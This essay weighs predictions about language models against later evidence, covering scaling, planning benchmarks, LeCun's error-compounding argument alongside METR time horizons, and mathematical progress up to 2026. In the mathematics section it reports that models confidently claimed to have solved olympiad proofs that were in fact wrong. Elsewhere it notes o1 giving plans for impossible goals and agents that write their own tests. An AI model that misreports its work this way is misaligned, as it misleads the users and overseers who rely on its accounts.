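In his reply to Marcus, Alexander gave a 90% chance that the first generally accepted AGI would descend in an important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3. He gave only a 40% chance that it would need no further paradigm shift, but at most additions such as sensors and a longer memory for text. He therefore thought the strong claim, even in this relaxed form, was more likely false than true.

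Dario Amodei, who advised on the 2020 scaling paper and now runs Anthropic, says that by scaling he never meant pretraining alone. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he described a document he wrote in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it, he argued that clever techniques matter little compared with about seven basic factors, including computation, the amount and variety of data, training time, and a training goal that keeps working at scale. Predicting text was one such goal and reinforcement learning was another. He was recalling the document nine years later, but his account fits OpenAI's work at the time, which included game-playing systems and robots.

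The newest statement of the case, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), gives pretraining the larger role. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He still considers those methods useful, so he isn't quite arguing for scaling alone either. None of these defenders committed to the strict claim that scaling alone is enough, which is the version critics find easiest to attack.

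### The claims to be scored

- Kaplan and colleagues, January 2020: larger language models will keep getting better at predicting text, but the measured laws will break down at or before roughly a trillion parameters.
- Branwen, 2020: ever larger networks trained on more varied data will develop increasingly sophisticated behavior without fundamentally new designs. Many benchmarks like WinoGrande will fall by 10 trillion parameters.
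- Alexander, June 2022: a larger but otherwise similar image generator will fix DALL-E's mistakes within three years.
- Alexander, June 2022: before 2030, a language model will be significantly better than those of 2022 by Marcus's own admission (97%), and one will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning (66%). The first AGI will descend from the deep learning behind GPT-3 (90%), will also do without the hand-built symbolic systems Marcus favors (66%), and will need no further paradigm shift at all (40%).
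- Sutskever, 2022 and 2023: a model that predicts text well enough must understand what produced it. Better pretraining and dedicated training will significantly improve reasoning in many steps.
- Aschenbrenner, June 2024: training will gain about five orders of magnitude over GPT-4 by the end of 2027. By 2027, AGI is "strikingly plausible", by which he meant models that could take over the job of an AI researcher or engineer. He gave no probability, though he also wrote that the world was "on course" for it.
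- Amodei, February 2026: within ten years there will be a "country of geniuses in a data center" (90%), and models will handle software engineering from end to end within one or two years. He was least sure about work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.
- Scaling alone, as a general position: more pretraining of the same kind will produce general intelligence. It has no agreed date.

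## The claim that language models cannot plan

Kambhampati's group started testing language models on planning in 2022, when many papers were crediting GPT-3 with surprising new abilities. He told The Next Web that GPT-3 was "pretty spectacularly bad" at even the simplest planning problems. *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark for planning, but said it was not claiming that language models could never plan. By 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues had made a stronger claim, writing that language models "cannot plan themselves" and were unlikely to acquire slow, deliberate reasoning on their own. LeCun went further at Davos in January 2025. He listed four essential abilities, including reasoning and complex planning, and said that language models are "not capable of any of this", according to the World Economic Forum transcript.

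"Language models can't plan" can mean at least four things: that they only recall plans they have seen, that they can't plan without outside tools, that nobody can guarantee their plans are correct, or that they can't plan in the physical world. The evidence on each is quite different.

### A planning problem with three blocks

In AI research, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action can happen, and effects, which are the changes it makes to the situation. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the plan reaches that action and the goal holds at the end.

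The standard toy example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time and can only lift a block that has nothing on top of it. Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands next to them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This plan works:

1. Lift C off A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

The goal has two parts, and completing either one first blocks the other. If the hand starts by putting B on C, A ends up at the bottom of the pile. If it clears A and puts it on B, then B can't move onto C until A comes off again. Kambhampati thinks a retrieved plan can't handle this kind of interference between steps. A simple program can check a proposed plan by simulating its steps.

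### PlanBench and the disguised blocks

In the 2022 tests, GPT-3 produced valid plans for 3 of 500 blocks problems, and a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions did so for 25. The researchers also gave 50 people one problem each, and 39 solved it. The benchmark became known as PlanBench, and the group kept testing new models on 600 of its problems, which have three to five blocks and need 2 to 16 steps.

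Blocksworld is common in textbooks and online, so a model might solve a problem by recalling a similar one. To test for this, the researchers made Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the same problems but renames the actions and relations. Their original version uses misleading ordinary words. Others use meaningless codes, such as "act3" for "stack" and "pred7" for "on" in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026). The prompt still gives all the rules, so the six-step plan above still works with the new names.

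A classical planner, a program written to search for plans, doesn't use the meanings of the names, so it does equally well on both versions. A model that finds plans by matching them to familiar text loses its cues. Disguising the names therefore helps to separate planning from recall, but a moderate drop in performance proves little, since people would presumably also find the problems harder with names like act3 and pred7.

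Models of GPT-4's generation did much worse on the disguised problems. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that GPT-4, given a worked example in the prompt, solved 34.3% of the ordinary problems and 4.3% of the disguised ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did best on the ordinary problems, solving 62.6%, but no model reached 5% on the disguised ones. Even when the researchers gave GPT-4 the translation back into ordinary terms, it solved only 10%. These results fit the explanation in the group's earlier study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), that the models were good at finding patterns but not at simulating the effects of actions.

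The same 2024 paper tested an early version of OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that had been out for a week. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The researchers worried that their disguise had leaked into the training data, so they made a new disguise from random strings. o1 solved 37.3% of those problems, while earlier models had scored zero.

But o1 solved only 23.6% of 110 larger ordinary problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. Of 100 problems with impossible goals, it identified 27 as impossible and gave a complete, and necessarily wrong, plan for 54. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems in every version, taking about a quarter of a second for each. o1 took about 40 seconds per ordinary problem and cost $42 per hundred, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4.

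Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that o1 had moved from approximate retrieval to approximate reasoning. They called it a "Large Reasoning Model" and considered it fundamentally different from earlier language models. But their best guess was that o1 was a language model, probably a modified GPT-4o, with extra reinforcement learning and a new procedure for using it. If so, it still counts as a language model in the broad sense.

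### "The Illusion of Thinking"

After o1, the critics' best remaining evidence was that the models' performance collapsed as problems grew. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules.

One puzzle was Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. That is 7 moves for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Another was River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two were Blocksworld and a puzzle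 with checkers.

On easy puzzles, models without reasoning training did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on hard ones both kinds fell to almost zero. In Tower of Hanoi, this drop came at around eight disks. As the puzzles approached the difficulty where they failed, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the solution method for Tower of Hanoi made no real difference. The researchers suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

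*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments. Writing out one Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens runs out of space at 12 or 13 disks. In someone else's replication, a model stopped partway and wrote that it was doing so to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program to print the moves, several models handled 15 disks, though he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. He also pointed out that Apple had marked models wrong for not solving River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which has no solution.

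Lawsen was right about River Crossing, and Apple's revised paper leaves out those cases. It also notes that the models mostly failed from three pairs onward, though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

The argument about output limits is much weaker. At 10 tokens a move, an eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit, and Lawsen accepts in his corrected version that the collapse came well before the limit was reached. He suggests that the models stopped early by choice. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move in eight-disk puzzles typically came at around move 40, which stopping early can't explain. A correct program shows that a model knows the method, but Apple was testing whether the model could carry it out. The researchers had ruled out tools because programs for these puzzles are well known and were probably in the training data.

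*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to give only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so no single answer was long, but it still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often because they moved disks back and forth without making progress. But in River Crossing, the model reliably solved cases with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It also had little difficulty with the small crossings in a boat for two, where Apple's models had failed. It struggled mainly with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

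The Hanoi failures therefore look real, but they are not very good evidence about planning. The standard method determines every move, so once a model knows it, the hard part is following it hundreds of times without a mistake. River Crossing requires more searching, and a different model did much better on it within months.

### Language models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025, updated 2026) ran the most demanding comparison of language models with classical planners in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They took eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, elevator control and package delivery, and generated 45 new tasks of each kind. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and the longest plans had more than 1,000 steps. The language models had no tools and one attempt per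 task, and a separate program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task on one processor core.

| System | Ordinary tasks solved (of 360) | Disguised tasks solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more ordinary tasks than any of the three classical planners in the study, two of which had won their tracks at the 2023 competition. It solved 44 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, compared with 23 for the planner Scorpion Maidu, but 16 tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 31. GPT-5 found one valid plan of 1,729 steps, so plan length no longer seemed to be much of a barrier.

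This experiment disguised the problems by replacing all names with random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks, a drop of 5.7%, although it often wrote far more reasoning. In four of the eight kinds of problem, that reasoning showed that the model regularly recognized the familiar puzzle behind the random strings. This is a possible flaw in the test, because the model might have drawn on solutions from its training data. But it never recognized the puzzle in the other four kinds, and its net loss was seven tasks in each group, which is hard to explain if it depended on recognition.

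DeepSeek-R1 solved 93 disguised tasks. Because other researchers can download and run the model, it is harder to argue that it contains a hidden search program than it would be for a closed commercial system such as Gemini.

The comparison doesn't make language models a sensible replacement for classical planners. A classical planner usually solves a task in seconds on one processor core, while the models need large clusters of specialized chips and orders of magnitude more energy. Corrêa and colleagues also accepted any valid plan, and they write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one.

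Weaker models may still fail completely. *EvoPlan* (2026), which describes a planner for robots, reproduces earlier results in which language models planning directly scored 0% on renamed blocks. Planning may also involve more than one ability. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) analyzed models' answers to eight kinds of planning question and found evidence of two distinct abilities, so a model that writes good plans may be worse at other parts of planning. It also describes models as still brittle on planning benchmarks, but the studies it cites as evidence are from 2024 and 2025.

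### Adding an outside checker

Kambhampati's group also tested its proposal to pair a language model with a reliable checker. Up to 15 rounds of corrections raised the success rate to 82% on blocks problems and 70% on delivery problems. The rate reached only about 10% on disguised blocks problems, because the checker can only reject bad plans and the model still has to generate a good one. On a travel-planning benchmark where GPT-3.5 had scored 0.7%, adding checkers for constraints such as the budget improved the result about sixfold.

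*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), from the same research program, found that checkers also improved the results of o1, a reasoning model. It describes o1 as a much better but still fallible source of guesses.

Today's coding agents look a lot like this proposal. An agent is a language model that writes code, uses tools to run it, reads the error messages and tries again. Kambhampati and colleagues count software tests and simulators as checkers, and they remark in a footnote that automated programming had already settled on this approach because it had no ready-made solver. An agent that has to pass tests someone else wrote fits the proposal fairly well.

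Agents depart from the proposal in other ways. Many write their own tests and decide when they have finished, so the check may be no better than the model's judgment. Even good tests cover only some of what can go wrong, whereas a plan checker compares every step with a complete set of rules. The proposal also requires checking a plan before anyone carries it out, while an agent often acts first and sees the result afterward, which is fine for drafting a program but not for deleting a database. Kambhampati and colleagues accused agent enthusiasts of confusing acting with planning, since being able to call a tool doesn't mean that a series of calls will reach the goal.

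An agent can produce working code by planning well or by guessing repeatedly, so its success doesn't show whether a model can plan by itself. Agents' growing time horizons don't show this either. Corrêa's experiment is much better evidence because the models received no feedback.

Kambhampati had also argued that models can't improve their plans by criticizing them. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports that they can, on tasks that include disguised block-stacking problems. Kambhampati's 2024 paper had left some room for this. It said there was no reason to expect useful criticism from a model unless its training included examples of corrections, and that developers might train models to check plans if nobody required guarantees of correctness.

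### Verdicts

The prediction that language models only recall plans has failed. Recall can't plausibly explain the 231 solved tasks, which were newly generated, used random names and were often very large. LeCun's remark at Davos was too sweeping when he made it, since o1 had solved about half of the small disguised problems four months earlier. The narrower claim that models without reasoning training can't plan reliably without meaningful names has held so far, and GPT-4.1, one such model, solved none of the disguised tasks.

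The claim that language models cannot plan without tools has failed. The best model, using no tools and only one attempt, matched specialized planners. The related claim about self-criticism has probably failed too, though the evidence is thinner.

The prediction that nobody can guarantee a language model's plans are correct has held so far. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 of the 360 ordinary tasks unsolved. Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner, left 126 unsolved, but classical planners derive their plans from the rules, so any plan they return is valid. A language model's plan may be wrong and look just as convincing as a valid one. Kambhampati recommended using an outside checker, which can catch wrong plans wherever someone can write down the rules.

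The claim that language models cannot plan in the physical world has held so far. In all of these tests, the researchers gave the model a complete and accurate list of the possible actions and their effects. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has no such list, and LeCun complained at Davos that no robot could do what a cat can do.

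## The claim that errors multiply as answers grow longer

LeCun also has a mathematical argument against language models, and it concerns the length of their answers. A model writes one token at a time and can't go back to erase one. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, draws all possible answers as a branching tree in which only some branches are correct. Each new token has a probability *e* of leaving the correct branches, and after that there is no way back. If *e* is the same for every token, whatever came before, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

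P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

For simplicity, we can count each token as a word. If *e*, the chance of an error at each token, is 0.1%, a 1,000-word answer has about a 37% chance of being correct. If *e* is 1%, the chance is about 0.004%.

LeCun concluded that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" because long answers diverge from correct ones, a problem he called "not fixable (without a major redesign)". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time. He had already used the formula in a 2023 talk, according to a set of online notes also titled *Objective-Driven AI*. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated his conclusion in September 2025.

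The formula also gives the length at which an answer has an even chance of being correct, roughly 0.69/*e*. That is 69 words if *e* is 1% and 693 words if *e* is 0.1%. Halving the error rate doubles the length. LeCun has acknowledged that training can reduce *e*, though he says it can never eliminate the problem. So even if the formula is exactly right, models can write longer answers with the same chance of being correct as *e* falls.

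### A constant rate, independence and no way back

The error rate varies from token to token. A model is much less likely to go wrong when finishing a half-written word than when choosing an approach to a proof. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured how success changed as tasks got longer, using 10,664 runs. The curve from LeCun's formula fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed. How steeply success fell depended on the type of task almost as much as on the model. The formula is therefore often a decent approximation, but *e* isn't a fixed property of a model.

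*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) points out that LeCun called independence a strong assumption when he presented the argument on Fridman's podcast. Repeated attempts at the same task give some idea of how far the assumption is from the truth. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin flip, all six would have had the same result only about 3% of the time. Success therefore depends more on whether the model can do the particular task than on whether it happens to make a mistake.

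The third premise, that a model cannot recover from a mistake, matters most. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on LessWrong, objects that a model can write a wrong answer while reasoning and then correct it. The chance of a wrong answer can then fall as the text gets longer. LeCun's tree can allow for this by counting a text with a corrected mistake as correct, but *e* is then the chance of a mistake that the model never corrects, which may be much smaller than the chance of making one.

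Suppose that one word in a thousand introduces a mistake and the model repairs 95% of them. A 1,000-word answer then has about a 95% chance of being correct, compared with 37% without repairs, and a 10,000-word answer has a 61% chance. The chance still falls exponentially with length, but 20 times more slowly. If every mistake can be repaired, the chance levels off above zero. With a 1% chance per word of repairing an outstanding mistake, it levels off at about 91%.

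The hard part of recovering from a mistake is noticing it. If a model commenting on a chess game writes that a queen was captured when it wasn't, it may go on to analyze a position that never occurred. LeCun has linked his argument to a known weakness of training by imitation: a system that has seen only correct behavior doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning weakens this objection because the model practices on its own attempts, including those with mistakes.

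Tests help even when a model is bad at noticing mistakes. At the worse error rate, 1%, a model that can only test a 1,000-word program as a whole needs about 23,000 attempts on average to get a correct one. If it can test the program in ten parts of 100 words, it needs fewer than three attempts per part on average, or about 27 short attempts altogether. This assumes that the tests catch every mistake, which real tests don't. Miranda (2026) also argues, in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, that the algebra is correct but may be a false model of systems that use a verifier.

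There is some direct evidence that models got better at recovering from mistakes. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) read transcripts of 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by a newer model. They found that the newer model was markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that hadn't worked. Agents still struggled in environments that gave them no clear feedback.

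### How long a task models can complete

That study introduced METR's time horizons, which are the best available record of how model performance changes with task length. METR pays skilled professionals, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, to do a set of tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to their success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

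In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the best public models at up to 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in the original study. The 27 hours come from a newer and harder set of tasks, so the comparison with 59 minutes is rough, but no plausible correction would eliminate the increase.

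However, a model that fails half the time is not much use for most work, and the horizons are much shorter when METR requires 80% success. *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong page (tdo, 2025), lists GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but doubled about as fast. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

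The estimates for long tasks are also uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explained that the existing tasks had become too easy to separate the best models. The task set in use at the time, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

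The trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, tenfold increases in task time are not all equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

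METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, since they are self-contained and most have a clear definition of success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from real work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The figures measure different things, so the ratios don't give the size of an error in METR's data. But if agents depend on quick feedback to recover from mistakes, one would expect a gap in this direction.

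### Whether success falls exponentially

LeCun's formula implies that the chance of success falls exponentially as an answer grows longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, found roughly that pattern in METR's original data. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then like a radioactive half-life, and it has a 25% chance of completing a task twice that long.

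This curve fitted the data about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord took it as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that all have to succeed, and that agents weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. His explanation is similar to LeCun's, except that it measures length in minutes of human work instead of tokens.

Success rates can decline exponentially with task length even while agents improve rapidly. In Ord's model, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks has about a 1.2% chance of failing in each minute that the work would take a human. If it succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks, the decline is still exponential, but the chance of failing each minute is 27 times lower, at about 0.04%. High reliability remains far off, since even this second agent would reach 99% success only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes.

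Ord no longer thinks the failure rate stays constant during a task. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted another researcher's finding that a curve with a falling failure rate fitted every model better. On that view, the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. A constant failure rate would make the 80% horizon 32% as long as the 50% horizon, but for GPT-5 it was only 18%. Newer models had lower failure rates throughout the task, but the shape of the curve had hardly changed. The failure rate seemed to fall faster for people than for AI agents.

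Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose that half of the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The failure rate is constant within each task, but the combined curve implies a 28% chance of failing in the first hour and only 10% in the fifth, because most successes on longer tasks are on easy ones. Zhao proves that a curve of METR's type is compatible with a constant failure rate whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for GPT-5. No such curve can rule out a failure rate that rises during a task.

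Repeated runs provide some of the missing information. If a model keeps succeeding on the same tasks and failing on the same others, differences between tasks can explain more of the curve, and there is less reason to think that the rate falls within each task. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model, and some evidence against a falling rate for five frontier models in the original data. The results rest on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and those for METR's later task set depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Settling the question would require experiments in which agents attempt the same task at several lengths.

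### What failed and what still stands

The prediction that long answers will diverge without a major redesign has failed. The best models still produce one token at a time, and they now complete tasks many times longer than the best models could when LeCun first made the argument. GPT-5's valid plan of 1,729 steps is another counterexample. If each step had a 1% chance of an unrepaired mistake, a plan that long would be correct about three times in 100 million.

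LeCun would have difficulty arguing that reasoning training and tools amount to the redesign he asked for, because models with both still generate text autoregressively, and he blamed autoregressive generation itself in his slides. He also listed using tools among the things such models are not good for.

His weaker claim, that training can reduce *e* but never remove it, has held so far. But it barely distinguishes language models from people, since the professionals in METR's original study succeeded only about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. They did do better on longer tasks than a constant error rate would predict. If their success rate had halved every 1.5 hours, it would have been about 0.4% at 12 hours, but Ord notes that it was still above 20%. He suggests that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, though a mixture of stronger and weaker participants could produce the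 same pattern.

The present data are not enough to determine whether success falls exponentially within a task. The argument still largely holds when a mistake can't be undone, such as an email sent in error, or when nothing reveals it in time. It is weaker when an agent can find and fix the mistake, for example by rewriting a function that fails a test.

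## The claim that language models cannot do serious mathematics

In a 2020 paper, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", let it continue the text five times, and found that it could not do the sum. They argued that "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only on text, would fail too. In their view, text contains form without meaning, so a system that has never counted anything cannot know what "three" refers to.

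In May 2020, before Bender and Koller had presented their paper, OpenAI described GPT-3, which was also trained only on text. Given solved examples in its prompt, GPT-3 answered every two-digit addition problem correctly in OpenAI's tests and about 80% of three-digit ones, but fewer than 10% of five-digit ones. The original claim had failed almost at once, and later critics tested harder mathematics.

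### Tests that language models failed

In a 2023 survey, Ernest Davis, who had tested GPT-3 with Marcus, concluded that no existing AI system could reliably solve word problems that combine elementary mathematics with everyday knowledge. This included systems that answered directly, wrote a program or translated the question into a formal language. But he thought it was unclear whether this weakness would matter for research in pure mathematics.

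In October 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic*, which tested whether models could handle small changes to familiar questions. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school word problems, into templates with changeable names and numbers. Filling in each template 50 times gave 5,000 questions. Most of the 25 models did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the originals, which suggests that their training data included some of the original questions.

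The researchers then added irrelevant remarks to the questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Such remarks lowered the accuracy of the most affected model by about 65 percentage points and that of the least affected, OpenAI's o1-preview, by about 17. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data.

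Both of these tests required only a final answer. *Proof or Bluff?*, which Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues published in March 2025, required complete proofs. They used the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release, so the models were very unlikely to have seen them in training. Six reasoning models attempted each problem four times, and experienced human judges graded each proof out of 7 points. The best model averaged about 2 points out of 42, and none of the nearly 150 proofs got full marks. The models usually claimed to have solved the problem anyway. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released at about the same time, later scored about a quarter of the points.

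### Forecasts of contest mathematics

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered forecasters prizes for accurately predicting scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on MATH. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. A Google model reached 50.3% in June 2022, about three years earlier than the forecasters expected.

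Alexander Wei, then Steinhardt's PhD student, had predicted that models would score 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic. Leading models were scoring well above 90% by that month, when Wei, who had since joined OpenAI, announced its gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

That result also settled a well-known bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagree about how suddenly AI will advance and had looked for a question on which their expectations differed. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at any of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% for a gold, which the two later treated as exactly 16%.

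In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six olympiad problems and scored 35 of 42 points, just enough for gold. OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medalists graded those proofs for OpenAI, while the olympiad's coordinators graded Google's. Christiano conceded the bet, although some people have disputed how its deadline should apply to OpenAI's model.

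On the gold medal, the Brier scores are:

- Christiano: (0.08 − 1)² = 0.846
- Yudkowsky: (0.16 − 1)² = 0.706

Both scores are much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. One reader of Christiano's post had placed bets that lowered an online prediction market's forecast from 58% to 40%, and even a forecast of 40% would have scored 0.36.

Yudkowsky gave the event twice the probability that Christiano did, though their Brier scores are fairly similar. Christiano counted this factor of two as one "bit" of credit for Yudkowsky. Someone who had trusted both forecasters equally, and who judged by this result alone, should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because the 92% he gave that outcome is 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%.

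Christiano later played down this calculation because neither of them had thought very carefully about the olympiad, and he said the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. But he had written beforehand that losing might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

Christiano's other forecast did well. The models missed problem 6, so his 4% scored 0.0016. His rule for identifying the hardest problem helped him. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a specialized system that writes formal proofs, had solved problem 6, which very few contestants managed. But under that rule, problem 3 counted as the hardest that year because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, and AlphaProof didn't solve problem 3.

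### How much the 2025 olympiad revealed

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the models' gold medals were less informative than they looked. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. An olympiad normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Chen rated the five 2025 problems that the models solved at 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the sixth at 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower.

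Models could already solve problems at that level. In May 2025 Google had announced that a version of Gemini solved a problem rated 30, from the US olympiad on which the models in *Proof or Bluff?* had done so badly. AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The problem rated 25 could be solved largely by substituting prime numbers into a given condition and seeing what followed. The sixth problem was far harder than anything an AI had solved, so failing it ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

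Epoch did see an advance in reliability. Each model had one submission per problem, and none of the five proofs had a logical gap. Four months earlier, models had been submitting confident proofs that were almost all wrong. The olympiad results are therefore weak evidence of how creative the models had become, but they do answer the criticism in *Proof or Bluff?*, which was about whether models could write a rigorous proof at all.

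### From contests to open problems

An olympiad problem has a known solution that a talented teenager can find in a few hours, while a research problem may have no known solution. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research problems they had solved but not published solutions to. Anthropic (2026) reported in a roundup that OpenAI claimed to have solved six, and added that the details of how they were solved mattered a lot.

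Language models then produced results on famous open problems. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample, found by Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra.

On August 1, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. In one problem, every pair of points in a set is connected by a line in one of *k* colors. If the set is large enough, three of the points must form a triangle of a single color. Six points are enough for two colors, and 17 for three. The new proof shows that the number needed grows faster than exponentially with the number of colors. Another result settled whether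 every group is "sofic", a question Mikhail Gromov raised in 1999. Groups are the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry, and a group is sofic if finite rearrangements can approximate it in a certain sense. OpenAI's model constructed a group that is not sofic.

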